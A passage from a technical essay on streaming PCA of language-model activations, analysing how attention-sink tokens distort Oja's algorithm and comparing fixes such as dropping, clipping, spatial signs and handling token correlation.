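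The theorem covers one token with a very long activation vector per text. Several such tokens could in principle create several dominant directions, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the activation vectors of Llama 2 7B's sink tokens are almost parallel after layer 2. These tokens therefore reinforce a single direction.

### What a sink token does to Oja's algorithm

In Oja's algorithm, the strength of an update depends on the step size times the squared length of the activation. If this product is 0.001 for an ordinary token of length 1, it is 1,000 for a sink token of length 1,000.

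Let the current estimate w have an overlap of 0.01 with the sink direction s, so that the two are almost perpendicular. The sink token multiplies the component along s by 1 + 1,000, which raises it from 0.01 to 10.01, and leaves the perpendicular component at 1.00. After rescaling, the overlap is

10.01 / √(10.01² + 1.00²) = 0.995.

A single token has brought w to within 6 degrees of s. The next text's sink token reduces the sin-squared error from 0.01 to about 0.00000001. If the ordinary tokens in between have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 1,023 of them turn w by only about 0.03 degrees.

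The algorithm has converged, because s is the top principal direction, but w no longer contains any information about the content of the text. Smaller steps don't help, because reducing the product to 0.001 for sink tokens requires steps a million times smaller, and ordinary tokens would then need a million times as many updates to have the same effect.

The first sink token in a stream also distorts a running mean. After one token, the mean equals the sink token. The second token then has a length of about 500 after centring, and the third about 333. The distortion takes 1,000 tokens to shrink to the length of an ordinary token, and until then ordinary tokens also pull w towards s. Delaying the updates to w until the mean has settled avoids this.

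The noisy power method can fail outright on the same data. Suppose it estimates one direction with blocks of 256 tokens, and only one block in four contains a sink token. That block moves the estimate to s. The next block contains no sink token, and because the method discards its old estimate after every block, the new estimate need not stay near s. The final estimate therefore depends on whether the last block contained a sink token. Using blocks that each span many texts prevents this.

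### What happens to the later directions

With sink tokens present, the second principal direction is the first that reflects content. Suppose ordinary tokens are roughly normally distributed, with a variance of 0.1 along one direction, 0.05 along another and 0.001 along each of 850 more, so their typical squared length is 1. Suppose also that one token in 1,024 is a sink of length 1,000, perpendicular to all these directions.

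The theorems still give a useful guarantee for the sink direction. V, which measures the noise in single activations, is about 980 million, but the eigengap is also large, at about 976. The main term of the bound, V/(gap² n), is therefore about 1,023/n, or roughly one divided by the number of texts.

The gap for separating the second direction from the third is only 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. M and V don't shrink with the gap, because they measure how much single activations deviate in every direction, including s. The table compares estimating the first content direction without sinks to estimating the plane of the top two directions with sinks. It sets constants and logarithms to one.

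| | Ordinary tokens only | With sink tokens |
|---|---|---|
| M, roughly the largest squared length | About 1 | 1,000,000 |
| V | 0.11 | 980 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li's bound | 40/n | 390 billion/n |
| First-order error | 11/n | 11/n |

With sinks, the bound is vacuous until the stream has passed 390 billion tokens. The sinks do not change the first-order error, which exact PCA attains and a well-tuned Oja's algorithm approaches. That error depends only on the interaction between top and tail directions, and in this example a sink token has no coordinate along any tail direction.

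Oja's update is also unaffected once s lies in the estimated subspace, because orthonormalising removes what a sink token adds along s and the other columns don't change. A nearly constant sink direction therefore takes up one of the k directions but does little other harm.

Real sink tokens are not exactly parallel. If each also has a component of length r perpendicular to s that differs in every text, one update tilts the estimate of s by about r/1,000 radians, which is only 0.06 degrees when r = 1. But these components also add variance in proportion to r². When r reaches 32, each sink token's perpendicular component adds as much variance as all 1,023 ordinary tokens in its text combined. The later principal directions may then describe differences between sink tokens instead of variation among ordinary tokens, even if the algorithm estimates them correctly.

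For a sink token of length 1,000, an r of 32 corresponds to an angle of only 1.8 degrees from s, and two such tokens would have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plot similarities close to 1 for Llama 2 7B, but not precisely enough to rule out an r of 32 at that length. If the sink is only 160 times as long as other tokens, as estimated above for that model, the angle would have to be 11 degrees, which is much less likely.

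The measurements of Sun, Chen and colleagues are also reassuring. Across 100 texts, the value largest in magnitude in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Each standard deviation is 5.5% of the average's magnitude, as expected if the sink vector varied only in length, not in direction.

### Heavy tails or a mixture?

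Sink tokens can make activations look heavy-tailed when the data are a mixture of ordinary activation vectors and rare, very long ones. In a distribution with a power-law tail, the probability that a vector is longer than t is proportional to t^(−p) for large t. If p is 4 or less, V is infinite, because it depends on the fourth power of the length. If p is 2 or less, even the covariance matrix is infinite. Larger samples from such a distribution keep producing longer vectors, in no particular direction.

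In a mixture with sinks of a fixed size, M and V are enormous but finite, and they do not grow with more data. Like all bounded data, such data is sub-Gaussian, though with a very large constant.

The sinks of Llama 2 7B look like a separate group. If token lengths in that model had a power-law tail with p = 4, the longest token in the top tenth of texts would be at least 2.2 times as long as in the bottom tenth, but the largest coordinate has a spread of only 5.5%.

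Kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, cannot capture this distinction. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. In the worked example, the coordinate along s has a kurtosis of about 1,022 across tokens because one token in 1,024 is a sink, and making the sinks ten times longer would barely change it.

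It is much less clear whether ordinary tokens have heavy tails once the sinks are removed. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, report kurtosis separately for the first token and for all the others. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average over layers was 1,657 for the first token and 352 for the others. But they computed kurtosis across the coordinates within each token, so a high value means that a few coordinates dominate a token's activation, not that some tokens have much larger norms than others.

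Their results show that removing the first token would not leave normally distributed coordinates. The largest coordinate averaged about 57,000 for the first token and about 7,000 for the others. The two groups also responded to different remedies. In a model with 60 million parameters, changing the attention formula to let heads attend to nothing cut the first token's kurtosis from 314 to 106 but left the other tokens' kurtosis at about 80. A different optimiser reduced the other tokens' kurtosis to 11 but the first token's only to 261.

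Large coordinates on ordinary tokens matter for PCA only if they vary. A coordinate that is about 7,000 on every token mostly shifts the mean, so centring removes it. If it varies by 10% from token to token, it adds a variance of 490,000 and could dominate the principal directions even without sink tokens.

*Expected Attention* (2025) describes a more favourable distribution, in which the activations entering the MLPs have a single peak and a roughly normal shape, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. This fits a mixture, but the evidence comes from histograms, which show little about rare events. It remains uncertain whether V is modest for ordinary tokens, because neither the histograms nor the kurtosis figures give the distribution of whole-token lengths after removing the sinks, or an estimate of its tail exponent.

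## Can extreme activations be handled in one pass without changing the answer?

Extreme activations are easy to handle in one pass, but nearly every way of doing so changes the matrix whose eigenvectors the algorithm estimates. The eigenvectors would stay the same if an activation's length were unrelated to its direction. Sink tokens violate this condition because their activations are all long and point in nearly the same direction. A researcher therefore has to choose which matrix's eigenvectors to estimate, and the covariance matrix of the ordinary tokens is usually the best choice for studying the content of text.

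Three of the repairs multiply each centred activation by a weight that depends only on its length r. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2018), in *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix*, treat them as one family:

- Dropping uses a weight of 1 up to a cutoff and 0 beyond it.
- Clipping uses a weight of 1 up to a radius c and c/r beyond it, which shortens long vectors to length c.
- Normalising uses a weight of 1/r throughout, which gives every vector length one.

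All three repairs provably keep the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in the same order, if the data form an elliptical cloud whose density falls with distance from its centre. For other data, each repair has to be judged separately.

In the previous section's example, ordinary tokens have a length of about 1, with variances of 0.1 and 0.05 along their two leading directions. One token in 1,024 is a sink of length 1,000, perpendicular to the ordinary tokens.

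### Dropping sink tokens

Dropping the sinks requires a program that can recognise them. Delisle and Tan tested one rule while training sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild each activation from a few learned directions. They removed activations whose centred length was more than ten times the median, and set the cutoff using the first 200,000 activations. The rule takes about 2d operations per token. The result is an estimate of the covariance matrix of the remaining tokens, provided the sinks are also excluded from the mean.

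The exact cutoff hardly matters when there is a wide gap between the activation lengths of sinks and other tokens. If the sink activations in Llama 2 7B are about 160 times as long as the others, cutoffs of 10 and 50 times the median length remove the same tokens. But if lengths tail off gradually, the resulting matrix depends on the cutoff.

Dropping only the first token of each text is riskier. Llama 2 7B also has a sink at the first full stop or line break, so the sink direction would remain the top principal component. In the example, the variance along that direction falls below 0.1 only if the rule misses no more than about one sink in 9,800.

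### Clipping long activations

Clipping keeps every token, and the radius determines how much the sinks still affect the result. In the example, a radius of 10 gives a variance of 100/1,024, or 0.098, along the sink direction. This is almost equal to the variance of 0.1 along the leading content direction, so an estimate from a realistic amount of data would mix the two directions. A radius of 2 reduces the sink variance to 0.004 and leaves ordinary tokens unchanged.

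Clipping also limits the length of every activation, which makes the convergence theorems useful again. With a clipping radius of 2, and with constants and logarithms set to one, Allen-Zhu and Li's bound for the leading content direction is about 160/n. Their bound for the plane containing that direction was 390 billion/n when the sinks were not clipped.

Han, Kim and Jung (2025), in *Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA*, bound the error of PCA after clipping when a fraction ε of the data is arbitrary and the rest is elliptical. The expected sine of the largest principal angle is at most

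2c²ε/gap + a sampling term,

where the gap is between the eigenvalues of the clipped ordinary data. For the leading content direction, the contamination term is 0.16 with a radius of 2 and 3.9, which is useless, with a radius of 10. The sampling term shrinks with more data but contains a factor of 256, and they acknowledge that their bounds could be tighter.

In their simulations with heavy-tailed data, the sine error rose to about 0.19 as the radius grew, and to nearly 1 when they added outliers. An intermediate radius worked best. For normally distributed data without outliers, a larger radius helped slightly.

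Raymaekers and Rousseeuw found that clipping at roughly the median length did poorly when 20% of the points were outliers along the direction of least variance. They got their best results by leaving the inner half of the data unchanged and moving distant points towards the centre. Their test was much harsher than data with one sink per thousand tokens, and they scored the whole covariance matrix, including the eigenvalues, rather than only the leading directions.

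### Dividing by length, or using the model's own normalisation

Llama and similar models already normalise activations, using an operation called RMSNorm. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain, each attention module and MLP receives √d × h/‖h‖ instead of the activation h. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which can be treated as part of the next weight matrix. Two activations that differ only in length therefore give every module the same input.

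This is a good reason to normalise when studying the modules' inputs. The target becomes the covariance matrix of the normalised vectors, and normalising adds about 3d operations per token. But length still affects the residual stream, because adding the same update changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

RMSNorm divides each activation by its length without first subtracting the mean activation, which can change the principal directions even for normally distributed data. Suppose activations have mean (10, 0), a variance of 4 horizontally and a variance of 1 vertically. Dividing them by their lengths puts them on a short, nearly vertical arc of the unit circle around (1, 0), so the top principal direction changes from horizontal to vertical. Subtracting the mean before dividing avoids this, but the result no longer matches what the modules receive.

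### Rescaling the coordinates

Another common fix is to divide each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, did this to residual-stream activations using statistics from 50,000 samples. The method stores only 2d numbers, the means and standard deviations, but it changes the PCA target from the covariance matrix to the correlation matrix.

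Suppose sinks dominate just two of 4,096 coordinates and always rise together in both. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance leaves the sink direction with a variance of about 2 out of a total of 4,096, so it may no longer be among the top components. But rescaling also makes every coordinate count equally, however little it varied before. The sinks also inflate the standard deviations of their own coordinates. At one sink per 1,024 tokens, a massive value of 2,622 gives its coordinate a standard deviation of about 82, and dividing by that shrinks the ordinary variation there to almost nothing.

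Whitening goes further by rescaling along the principal directions to make the variance equal in every direction. Delisle and Tan tested it for sparse autoencoders, but it is useless before PCA because it needs the full covariance matrix and leaves no dominant directions to find.

### Removing a known sink direction

A program can also estimate a unit vector s along the sink direction from a small sample of sinks, and replace each centred activation x with x − s(sᵀx). This takes about 4d operations per token and requires storing d numbers. PCA then estimates the eigenvectors of PCP, where C is the covariance matrix of all the tokens and P = I − ssᵀ.

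If s is exactly an eigenvector of C, all the other eigenvectors stay the same, so this is the only repair that keeps the original answer for the later directions without assuming anything about the shape of the data. But it also removes any variation of ordinary tokens along s, which dropping would preserve.

The estimate of s has to be accurate. In the example, an error of 0.6 degrees leaves each sink with a remainder of length 10, enough to rival the leading content direction. Real sinks also differ slightly in direction, and projecting out a single s cannot remove those differences. Clipping what remains after the projection deals with both problems.

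### Spatial signs and the elliptical model

Spatial signs are vectors, or differences between two vectors, divided by their length. Statisticians use them for data so heavy-tailed that ordinary PCA fails. The theory assumes an elliptical model, in which each data vector has the form

x = μ + R Σ^(1/2) u.

Here u is a random direction, uniform on the unit sphere, and Σ is a fixed matrix that stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. R is a positive random number, independent of u, that determines how far the point lies from the center. R² follows a chi-squared distribution for normal data, but R can have a much heavier tail for other data. If the covariance matrix exists, it is a multiple of Σ.

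Han and Liu (2013), in *ECA*, short for elliptical component analysis, estimate the eigenvectors of Σ from the matrix

K = average of (x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ / ‖x − x′‖² over pairs of data points x and x′.

This matrix is called the multivariate Kendall's tau. It has the same eigenvectors as Σ, and Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar give a short proof:

1. The mean cancels in the difference x − x′, which leaves Σ^(1/2)w with w = Ru − R′u′.
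2. Rotating w does not change its distribution, so its direction is uniform and independent of its length.
3. Dividing by ‖x − x′‖ cancels the length of w. The sign therefore has the same distribution as Σ^(1/2)u/‖Σ^(1/2)u‖, in which R no longer appears.
4. Along the i-th eigenvector of Σ, with eigenvalue λᵢ, the sign has coordinate √λᵢ uᵢ/√D, where D = Σ λⱼuⱼ². Reversing the sign of uᵢ leaves D unchanged, so the average product of two different coordinates is zero. K therefore has the same eigenvectors as Σ.
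5. The eigenvalues of K are λ̃ᵢ, the average of λᵢuᵢ²/D. Exchanging uᵢ² with uⱼ² and averaging the two cases shows that λ̃ᵢ > λ̃ⱼ whenever λᵢ > λⱼ, so the order is also the same.

Spatial signs change the eigenvalues. For a two-dimensional normal distribution with variances 4 and 1, the λ̃ values are 2/3 and 1/3, so the top direction's share falls from 80% to 67%. Spatial signs therefore can't measure captured variance, but a second pass over the original data can.

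Han and Liu show that, for elliptical data, the error in the top direction falls at a rate of about √(r log d/n), where r is the total variance divided by λ₁. Ordinary PCA has the same rate on sub-Gaussian data. For several directions, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a similar rate that depends on the eigengap of K instead of the original eigengap.

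Computing K from every pair takes on the order of n²d² operations. *Spatial Sign based Principal Component Analysis for High Dimensional Data* (Zhao, Wang and Feng, 2024) reduces this to nd² by subtracting an estimated centre and using one sign per data point. Both methods store a d × d matrix.

### A streaming version

Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar avoid that matrix. Their program takes two data points at a time, computes the spatial sign of their difference and discards the originals. It then passes the sign to their averaged version of Oja's algorithm, described earlier, which doesn't require the eigengap as an input.

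Each sign has length one, so the convergence theorem's limit on individual data points holds automatically. The only assumption about R is that its distribution is continuous. From n pairs, the sin-squared error is at most a constant times

(1/n) × Σ σ̃ᵢⱼ²/(λ̃ᵢ − λ̃ⱼ)²,

times a logarithmic factor that depends on the acceptable chance of failure, plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The sum runs over each top direction i and tail direction j, and σ̃ᵢⱼ² is the average squared product of the sign's coordinates along them. The theorem still requires a very long stream when the gap is small. Rescaling the data can't relax this requirement, because the signs always have a total variance of 1.

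According to Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar, discarding the lengths loses nothing in high dimensions, but this holds only when the variance is spread over many directions. D is then almost constant, and the sum becomes the lowest achievable error for normal data. Their simulations use more concentrated spectra, for which the sum is 35% to 76% larger than the value given by the formula for normal data.

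The simulations use extremely heavy-tailed data. The centre μ is 5 in every coordinate, and R comes from an F distribution with such a heavy tail that even the average of √R is infinite. The data therefore have no finite mean or covariance matrix, but the eigenvectors of Σ still exist. With 800 to 6,400 data points, the streaming method's error stayed within a constant factor of the two matrix methods' errors. In further tests with 100, 200 and 400 dimensions, the error depended on the sum above, not on the number of dimensions.

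Overlapping pairs, in which each data point appears in two successive differences, gave smaller errors than separate pairs. The theorem doesn't cover overlapping pairs, because their successive signs are dependent even when the data points are independent.

### When length depends on direction

The elliptical model requires R to be independent of u. An activation's length can still vary with its direction, since an ellipsoid is longer along some axes than others, but long and short activations must have the same principal directions. A researcher can check this by running PCA on each group separately. Sink tokens fail this check because a token 160 times as long as the others almost certainly points along the sink direction.

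Signs can still work well on such data, for a different reason. In the running example, about one pair in 500 contains exactly one sink, so the sink direction has an eigenvalue of 0.002 in K, compared with about 0.09 and 0.05 for the two leading content directions. The sink direction therefore falls from first to third, and the top two directions are those of the ordinary tokens.

This depends on sinks being rare. If each text has only 16 tokens, about 12% of pairs contain exactly one sink, and the sink direction is the top principal component again. Short prompts are common in interpretability experiments, so dropping the sinks before computing signs is safer.

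In a simpler example, dividing each vector by its length rotates the first principal component by 90 degrees. Let x be (10, 0) or (−10, 0) with total probability 0.1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) with total probability 0.9, with both signs equally likely. The mean is zero. The variance is 0.1 × 100 = 10 horizontally and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 vertically, so ordinary PCA returns the horizontal axis. After the division, the variances are 0.1 and 0.9, so PCA returns the vertical axis.

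| Repair | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.9 | Horizontal |
| Drop vectors longer than 5 | 0 | 1 | Vertical |
| Clip at 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | Horizontal |
| Clip at 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Vertical |
| Divide by length | 0.1 | 0.9 | Vertical |
| Signs of differences, skipping identical pairs | 0.31 | 0.69 | Vertical |
| Give each coordinate unit variance | 1 | 1 | None |
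| Remove the horizontal axis | 0 | 0.9 | Vertical |

Each result is correct for its own matrix, so more data would not make them agree. With clipping, the answer changes at a radius of 3, where the two variances are equal.

### Which answer does an interpreter want?

The vertical axis better describes how a typical token varies. If the long vectors are sinks, they carry almost no information about the text, and the horizontal axis only separates sinks from everything else. Some evidence suggests that length can also mislead other interpretability methods. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. Features in the standard kind responded to the length of an activation, and on unusually long activations its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. The other kind scored features by their angle to the activation, and its single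 features were better at identifying concepts in eight tasks. This supports taking direction into account, although the study did not test PCA.

The horizontal axis is the better answer when the goal is to compress activations and put them back into the model. Keeping only the vertical axis would lose 92% of the total variance, and the lost part can be essential to the model, as with the massive activations in Llama 2 7B.

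Length may also carry meaning among ordinary tokens. If the long vectors in the example came from computer code, and their length reflected how strongly the model represented some property of that code, dividing by length would hide the effect of interest. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw note that signs also increase the weight of points close to the centre, so an activation that barely differs from the average counts as much as any other.

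For most studies of content, the clearest choice is therefore to drop the sink tokens and keep the remaining tokens' activations at their original lengths. The target is then easy to state, and the researcher can report the sink direction separately. Signs are a useful second analysis if the remaining tokens also have heavy tails.

### Outlier-robust streaming PCA

Dropping activations by length can't remove outliers of ordinary length that all point the same way. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that handles these too. The algorithm requires independent data points and receives ε, the fraction of outliers, as an input. The other 1 − ε of the stream must come from a sub-Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, but the outliers can come from any distribution.

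The algorithm looks for directions in which a few points inflate the variance:

1. Multiply a random vector repeatedly by the second-moment matrices of fresh batches, without storing those matrices. This gives a random mixture v of the current top directions.
2. Estimate the ordinary variance along v, leaving out roughly the most extreme 3ε of the projections.
3. If the extreme projections add too much variance, choose a threshold T and from then on ignore every point x with |vᵀx| > T.
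4. Repeat until the variance of the remaining points is consistent with the robust estimate, then return one of their top directions.

Without the random mixture, outliers perpendicular to a particular top direction could pass through the filter. Each filter consists of only v and T, so the program can store all of them and apply them to every new point.

With probability 0.99, the variance along the returned direction u satisfies

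uᵀΣu ≥ (1 − O(ε log(1/ε))) λ₁,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. No eigengap is necessary, because u only has to capture nearly as much ordinary variance as the best direction. The guarantee covers one direction, not k.

Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm stores d/ε numbers and needs d²/ε⁵ data points. With d = 4,096 and one sink per 1,024 tokens (ε ≈ 0.001), the guarantee limits the loss of variance to about 0.7% if the hidden constant is one. Before logarithmic factors, the algorithm would store 4.2 million numbers, a quarter as many as the full covariance matrix, and those factors could easily use up the saving. It would also need about 2 × 10²² activations. Setting ε to 0.01, well above the true rate, cuts memory tenfold but still requires about 10¹⁷ activations and raises the bound on the loss to about 5%. These are upper bounds from a proof, so the algorithm might need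 far less data in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee its accuracy on a stream of realistic length.

Sink tokens count as contamination under this definition, which only requires them to be rare, even though they are a regular part of the model and the model depends on them. Treating them as contamination, like dropping them, makes the covariance matrix of the ordinary tokens the target. Because their activation vectors are so long, a length cutoff can find sink tokens with far less data and computation.

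The same definition can apply to tokens that a researcher interpreting the model wants to keep. Suppose a model represents a rare language along its own direction, which is active on one token in 5,000. If these activations have large enough norms to make the direction dominant, ordinary PCA will find it. But an outlier-robust algorithm with ε set to 1/1,024 may filter these activations out and still satisfy its guarantee.

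## What happens when neighbouring tokens are correlated or arrive in a bad order?

Correlation between neighbouring tokens makes a streaming PCA estimate noisier, because a thousand tokens from one document carry less information than a thousand tokens from a thousand documents. If the steps are small enough, the correlation does not change which directions the algorithm converges to. Running the model on more documents is the most effective way to reduce the noise. A bad order is a separate problem that affects only methods that give some tokens more influence than others. Frequent Directions and randomised sketches have guarantees that hold in any order, but when several directions have similar variance, they need a much larger sketch to guarantee the directions themselves than to guarantee the captured variance.

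### How long activations stay correlated

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a model's activations are at different distances along a text. At each position they subtracted the mean activation over many texts, and they rescaled the results so that the average squared length was 1. They then averaged the dot product between the last activation in each text and the activation τ tokens earlier:

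c(τ) = average of x_T · x_(T−τ).

This autocorrelation is 1 at a lag of zero, and 0 when activations τ tokens apart are uncorrelated. It is the average of the autocorrelations along each principal direction, weighted by variance, so a value of 0.1 could mean that every direction has an autocorrelation of 0.1, or that a tenth of the variance stays constant along the text while the rest changes at every token.

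In the five models measured, from Pythia 160M to Gemma 2 9B, the autocorrelation vanished within a few tokens in the shallowest layers. In deeper layers it was larger at every lag and reached a plateau that lasted for the whole text.

The plateau comes from differences between texts. It disappeared when Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each text's mean activation. When they instead shuffled the tokens within each text, the decay disappeared and only the plateau remained. Apart from a small correction, the plateau's height is the share of the variance that lies between texts. The remaining within-text correlation grew through the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off.

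These measurements used activations with their most extreme coordinates clipped, which could have hidden the effect of massive activations. In a repeat on Gemma 2 9B without clipping, the curves decayed at the same rate, and total correlation was slightly higher in the deeper layers.

Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute the correlation to features of the text that the model keeps representing for many tokens. To test this, they removed single sparse-autoencoder features from the last layers with available autoencoders. Removing one long-lasting feature reduced the autocorrelation during its active stretch by 3% to 13%, depending on the model, while removing a short-lived feature reduced it by at most 0.7%. Part of this difference may be due to size, because the long-lasting features also made up more of the activation in the case they checked.

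In a preliminary experiment posted on a forum in 2026, a researcher ran 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each through Gemma 2 2B and took the activations at layer 12. For each direction, the researcher recorded the lag at which the autocorrelation of the activations' coordinates first fell below a threshold. It fell below the threshold within one token for at least 90% of the top 256 principal directions and at least 90% of random directions.

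The researcher also searched for directions whose coordinates best predicted their own later values. About 31 of these directions accounted for most of the long-lasting correlation. Random directions within their span typically stayed correlated for 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 tokens for random directions within the span of the top 31 principal directions.

A slow direction can be a combination of fast ones. Suppose 100 principal directions have equal variance, and a slowly changing signal lies along their diagonal. The signal makes up only 1% of the variance along each principal direction, so each has an autocorrelation of at most about 0.01, even if the signal barely changes from token to token. This fits the experiment, where the top 31 principal directions contained only 9% of the slow subspace and the top 256 contained 52%.

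The experiment subtracted each document's mean before computing the autocorrelations, so it could not detect differences that last for a whole document. A principal direction that separates legal texts from recipes could appear to decorrelate within one token. The result therefore describes only variation within documents and leaves out the plateau that Cagnetta and Acevedo found.

### A convergence theorem for correlated data

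In *Streaming PCA for Markovian Data*, Kumar and Sarkar (2023) proved a guarantee for Oja's algorithm on data from a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each state has its own distribution of data vectors, and the chain produces one vector at each step.

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, and |λ₂(P)| is the second largest in absolute value. The closer |λ₂(P)| is to 1, the longer the chain takes to forget its starting state. After a burn-in, the main term of the bound on the sin-squared error is a constant times

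V/(gap² n) × 1/(1 − |λ₂(P)|).

This is the rate for independent data, multiplied by a factor that depends on how long correlations in the chain last. For example, when |λ₂(P)| = 0.8, streaming PCA needs about five times as much data. If a stream changes topic once every 1,000 tokens on average and each new topic is independent of the last, |λ₂(P)| is about 0.999 and the factor is about 1,000, so each stretch on one topic counts as a single data point in the bound.

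The table compares the theorem's assumptions with a stream of text.

| Assumption | Does text satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The next state depends only on the current state | Only if the state includes all the text so far, because attention can use any earlier token |
| Every state can lead to every other | Plausibly, if the stream keeps starting new documents |
| The chain has no fixed period | Not if every text has the same length and the state includes the token's position |
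| The chain is reversible, with the same statistics forwards and backwards | No: "of the" is common and "the of" is rare |
| The chain starts in its long-run distribution | No, because the stream starts with a first token, but a burn-in would solve this |
| The data have mean zero | Only after centring |
| Single data points have limited length | Yes, but with sink tokens the limit is enormous |

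The fixed period matters because researchers often cut text into passages of equal length. If every passage has 1,024 tokens, a sink token arrives exactly once every 1,024 tokens. A chain with a fixed period has |λ₂(P)| = 1, which makes the factor infinite.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to text. Its constants would also make it useless at realistic sizes. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 10, 8 and 820 copies of 0.1, the burn-in would be about 250 billion tokens even if the chain forgot its state almost immediately. Oja's algorithm may still work on text but, as the proof indicates, its steps must be small enough that the estimate hardly moves during one correlated stretch. If correlations last for a whole document, the algorithm needs much smaller steps than it would for independent tokens.

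A common way to reduce correlation is to keep only every k-th data point. Kumar and Sarkar show that this makes the guarantee worse by a factor of log n, because k has to grow with log n to keep the remaining points almost independent, and the algorithm discards everything in between. They simulated 1,000-dimensional vectors from a ten-state chain with |λ₂(P)| of about 0.8. Oja's algorithm on all the data did about as well as exact PCA, and much better than Oja's algorithm on every tenth point.

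### Why slow coordinates can be harmless

PCA doesn't necessarily become less accurate when activations change slowly along one direction. Let y be an activation's coordinate along the top principal direction and z its coordinate along another. As with independent data, the estimated top direction tilts towards the other by the average of yz divided by the difference between the two directions' eigenvalues. The additional error from correlated tokens therefore depends on how long the product yz stays correlated, not on how long y or z alone does.

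For n values of yz with autocorrelation ρ(τ), the variance of their average is larger than for independent values by a factor of about

1 + 2 × (ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) + …).

If y and z are independent of each other, ρ(τ) is the autocorrelation of y times that of z. Suppose both are normally distributed, with autocorrelations that decay as a, a², a³ and so on for y, and as b, b², b³ and so on for z. The factor is then

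(1 + ab)/(1 − ab).

| Lag-one correlation of y | Lag-one correlation of z | Increase in error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.5 times |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 times |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 0 | None |

A slow coordinate does no harm when the other coordinate is uncorrelated from token to token, because the product of the two then gets a fresh random sign at each token. In the example with eigenvalues 10, 8 and 820 copies of 0.1, the expected sin-squared error of the top direction is 28/n for independent tokens, and it stays at 28/n if only the top direction is slow. It rises to about 199/n if the second direction is also slow and both have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens.

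In the Gemma experiment, most principal directions decorrelated within a token, so correlation within documents should add little to the error of most pairs of directions. If two directions are not independent of each other, the factor has an extra term, the product of the correlations between each coordinate and the other's later values. This term is also small when a slow signal is spread over many principal directions.

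### How many tokens is a document worth?

Differences between documents can matter much more, because they last for every token in a document. Suppose each document contributes m tokens, and the products yz of any two tokens in the same document have correlation r. Averaging over all the tokens then gives a variance that is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

For large m, even a small r has a large effect. If a tenth of the variance along each of two independent directions lies between documents, r is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With 1,024 tokens per document, the factor is 11.2. The table shows how many independent tokens a document is equivalent to when r = 0.01.

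| Tokens used from each document | Increase in error variance | Equivalent independent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.15 times | 14 |
| 64 | 1.63 times | 39 |
| 256 | 3.55 times | 72 |
| 1,024 | 11.2 times | 91 |

A document of any length is equivalent to at most 1/r = 100 independent tokens. If the number of stored activations is limited, it therefore helps to use more documents and take fewer tokens from each. A million activations from 977 complete documents are equivalent to about 89,000 independent tokens, while a million from 15,625 documents, with 64 tokens from each, are equivalent to about 613,000.

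If compute for running the model is the limit, discarding tokens is wasteful, because the model has to process a whole document to produce activations throughout it. Using all 1,024 tokens from each of the 15,625 documents would be equivalent to using 1.4 million independent tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 64 directions per layer, an Oja update at every layer takes only about 0.1% as much computation as the forward pass. Running the model on only the first 64 tokens of each document would take little compute, but it would change the principal components being estimated, because activations also depend on position.

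### Shuffling, and treating a document as one data point

Another remedy is a shuffle buffer, which holds a fixed number of activations. Each new activation replaces a randomly chosen one, which then goes to the PCA algorithm. With 100,000 activations in the buffer and 1,024 tokens per document, two successive outputs come from the same document only about 0.5% of the time.

Shuffling makes the stream look more like independent data but adds no information. Exact PCA gives the same result in any order, so the factor of 11.2 remains. Shuffling only prevents the extra error that arises when an algorithm processes similar tokens together. In the noisy power method, for example, a block of 10,000 consecutive tokens covers about ten documents and is worth only about 890 independent tokens. The method discards its old estimate after each block, so those ten documents strongly influence the next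 estimate.

A buffer of 100,000 activations at width 4,096 also takes 819 MB in 16-bit numbers, twelve times as much as the exact covariance matrix. It takes less memory to shuffle the documents before running the model and to build each update from many documents that the GPU processes in parallel.

Treating each document as a single batch solves the theoretical problem more completely. Jain and colleagues' guarantee for Oja's algorithm also covers independent batches, so it allows any correlation within a document if a researcher draws documents independently and uses one batch per document. In that case, n is the number of documents, and every document has equal weight regardless of its length. Huang and colleagues' theorem extends this to k directions. The documents must still be independent, and near-duplicates and pages from the same website are not. In the Gemma experiment, some slow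 directions tracked website templates and formatting.

Batches of this kind also reduce the noise from sink tokens. In the earlier example with one sink per 1,024 tokens, a single token's matrix can deviate from the average by up to about 1,000,000. If every document has exactly one sink, each batch contains a contribution of about 977 along the sink direction, and only the variation in that contribution counts as noise. The values in Llama 2 7B suggest a 5.5% spread in the length of sink vectors, so the contribution typically varies by about 107.

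### Frequent Directions

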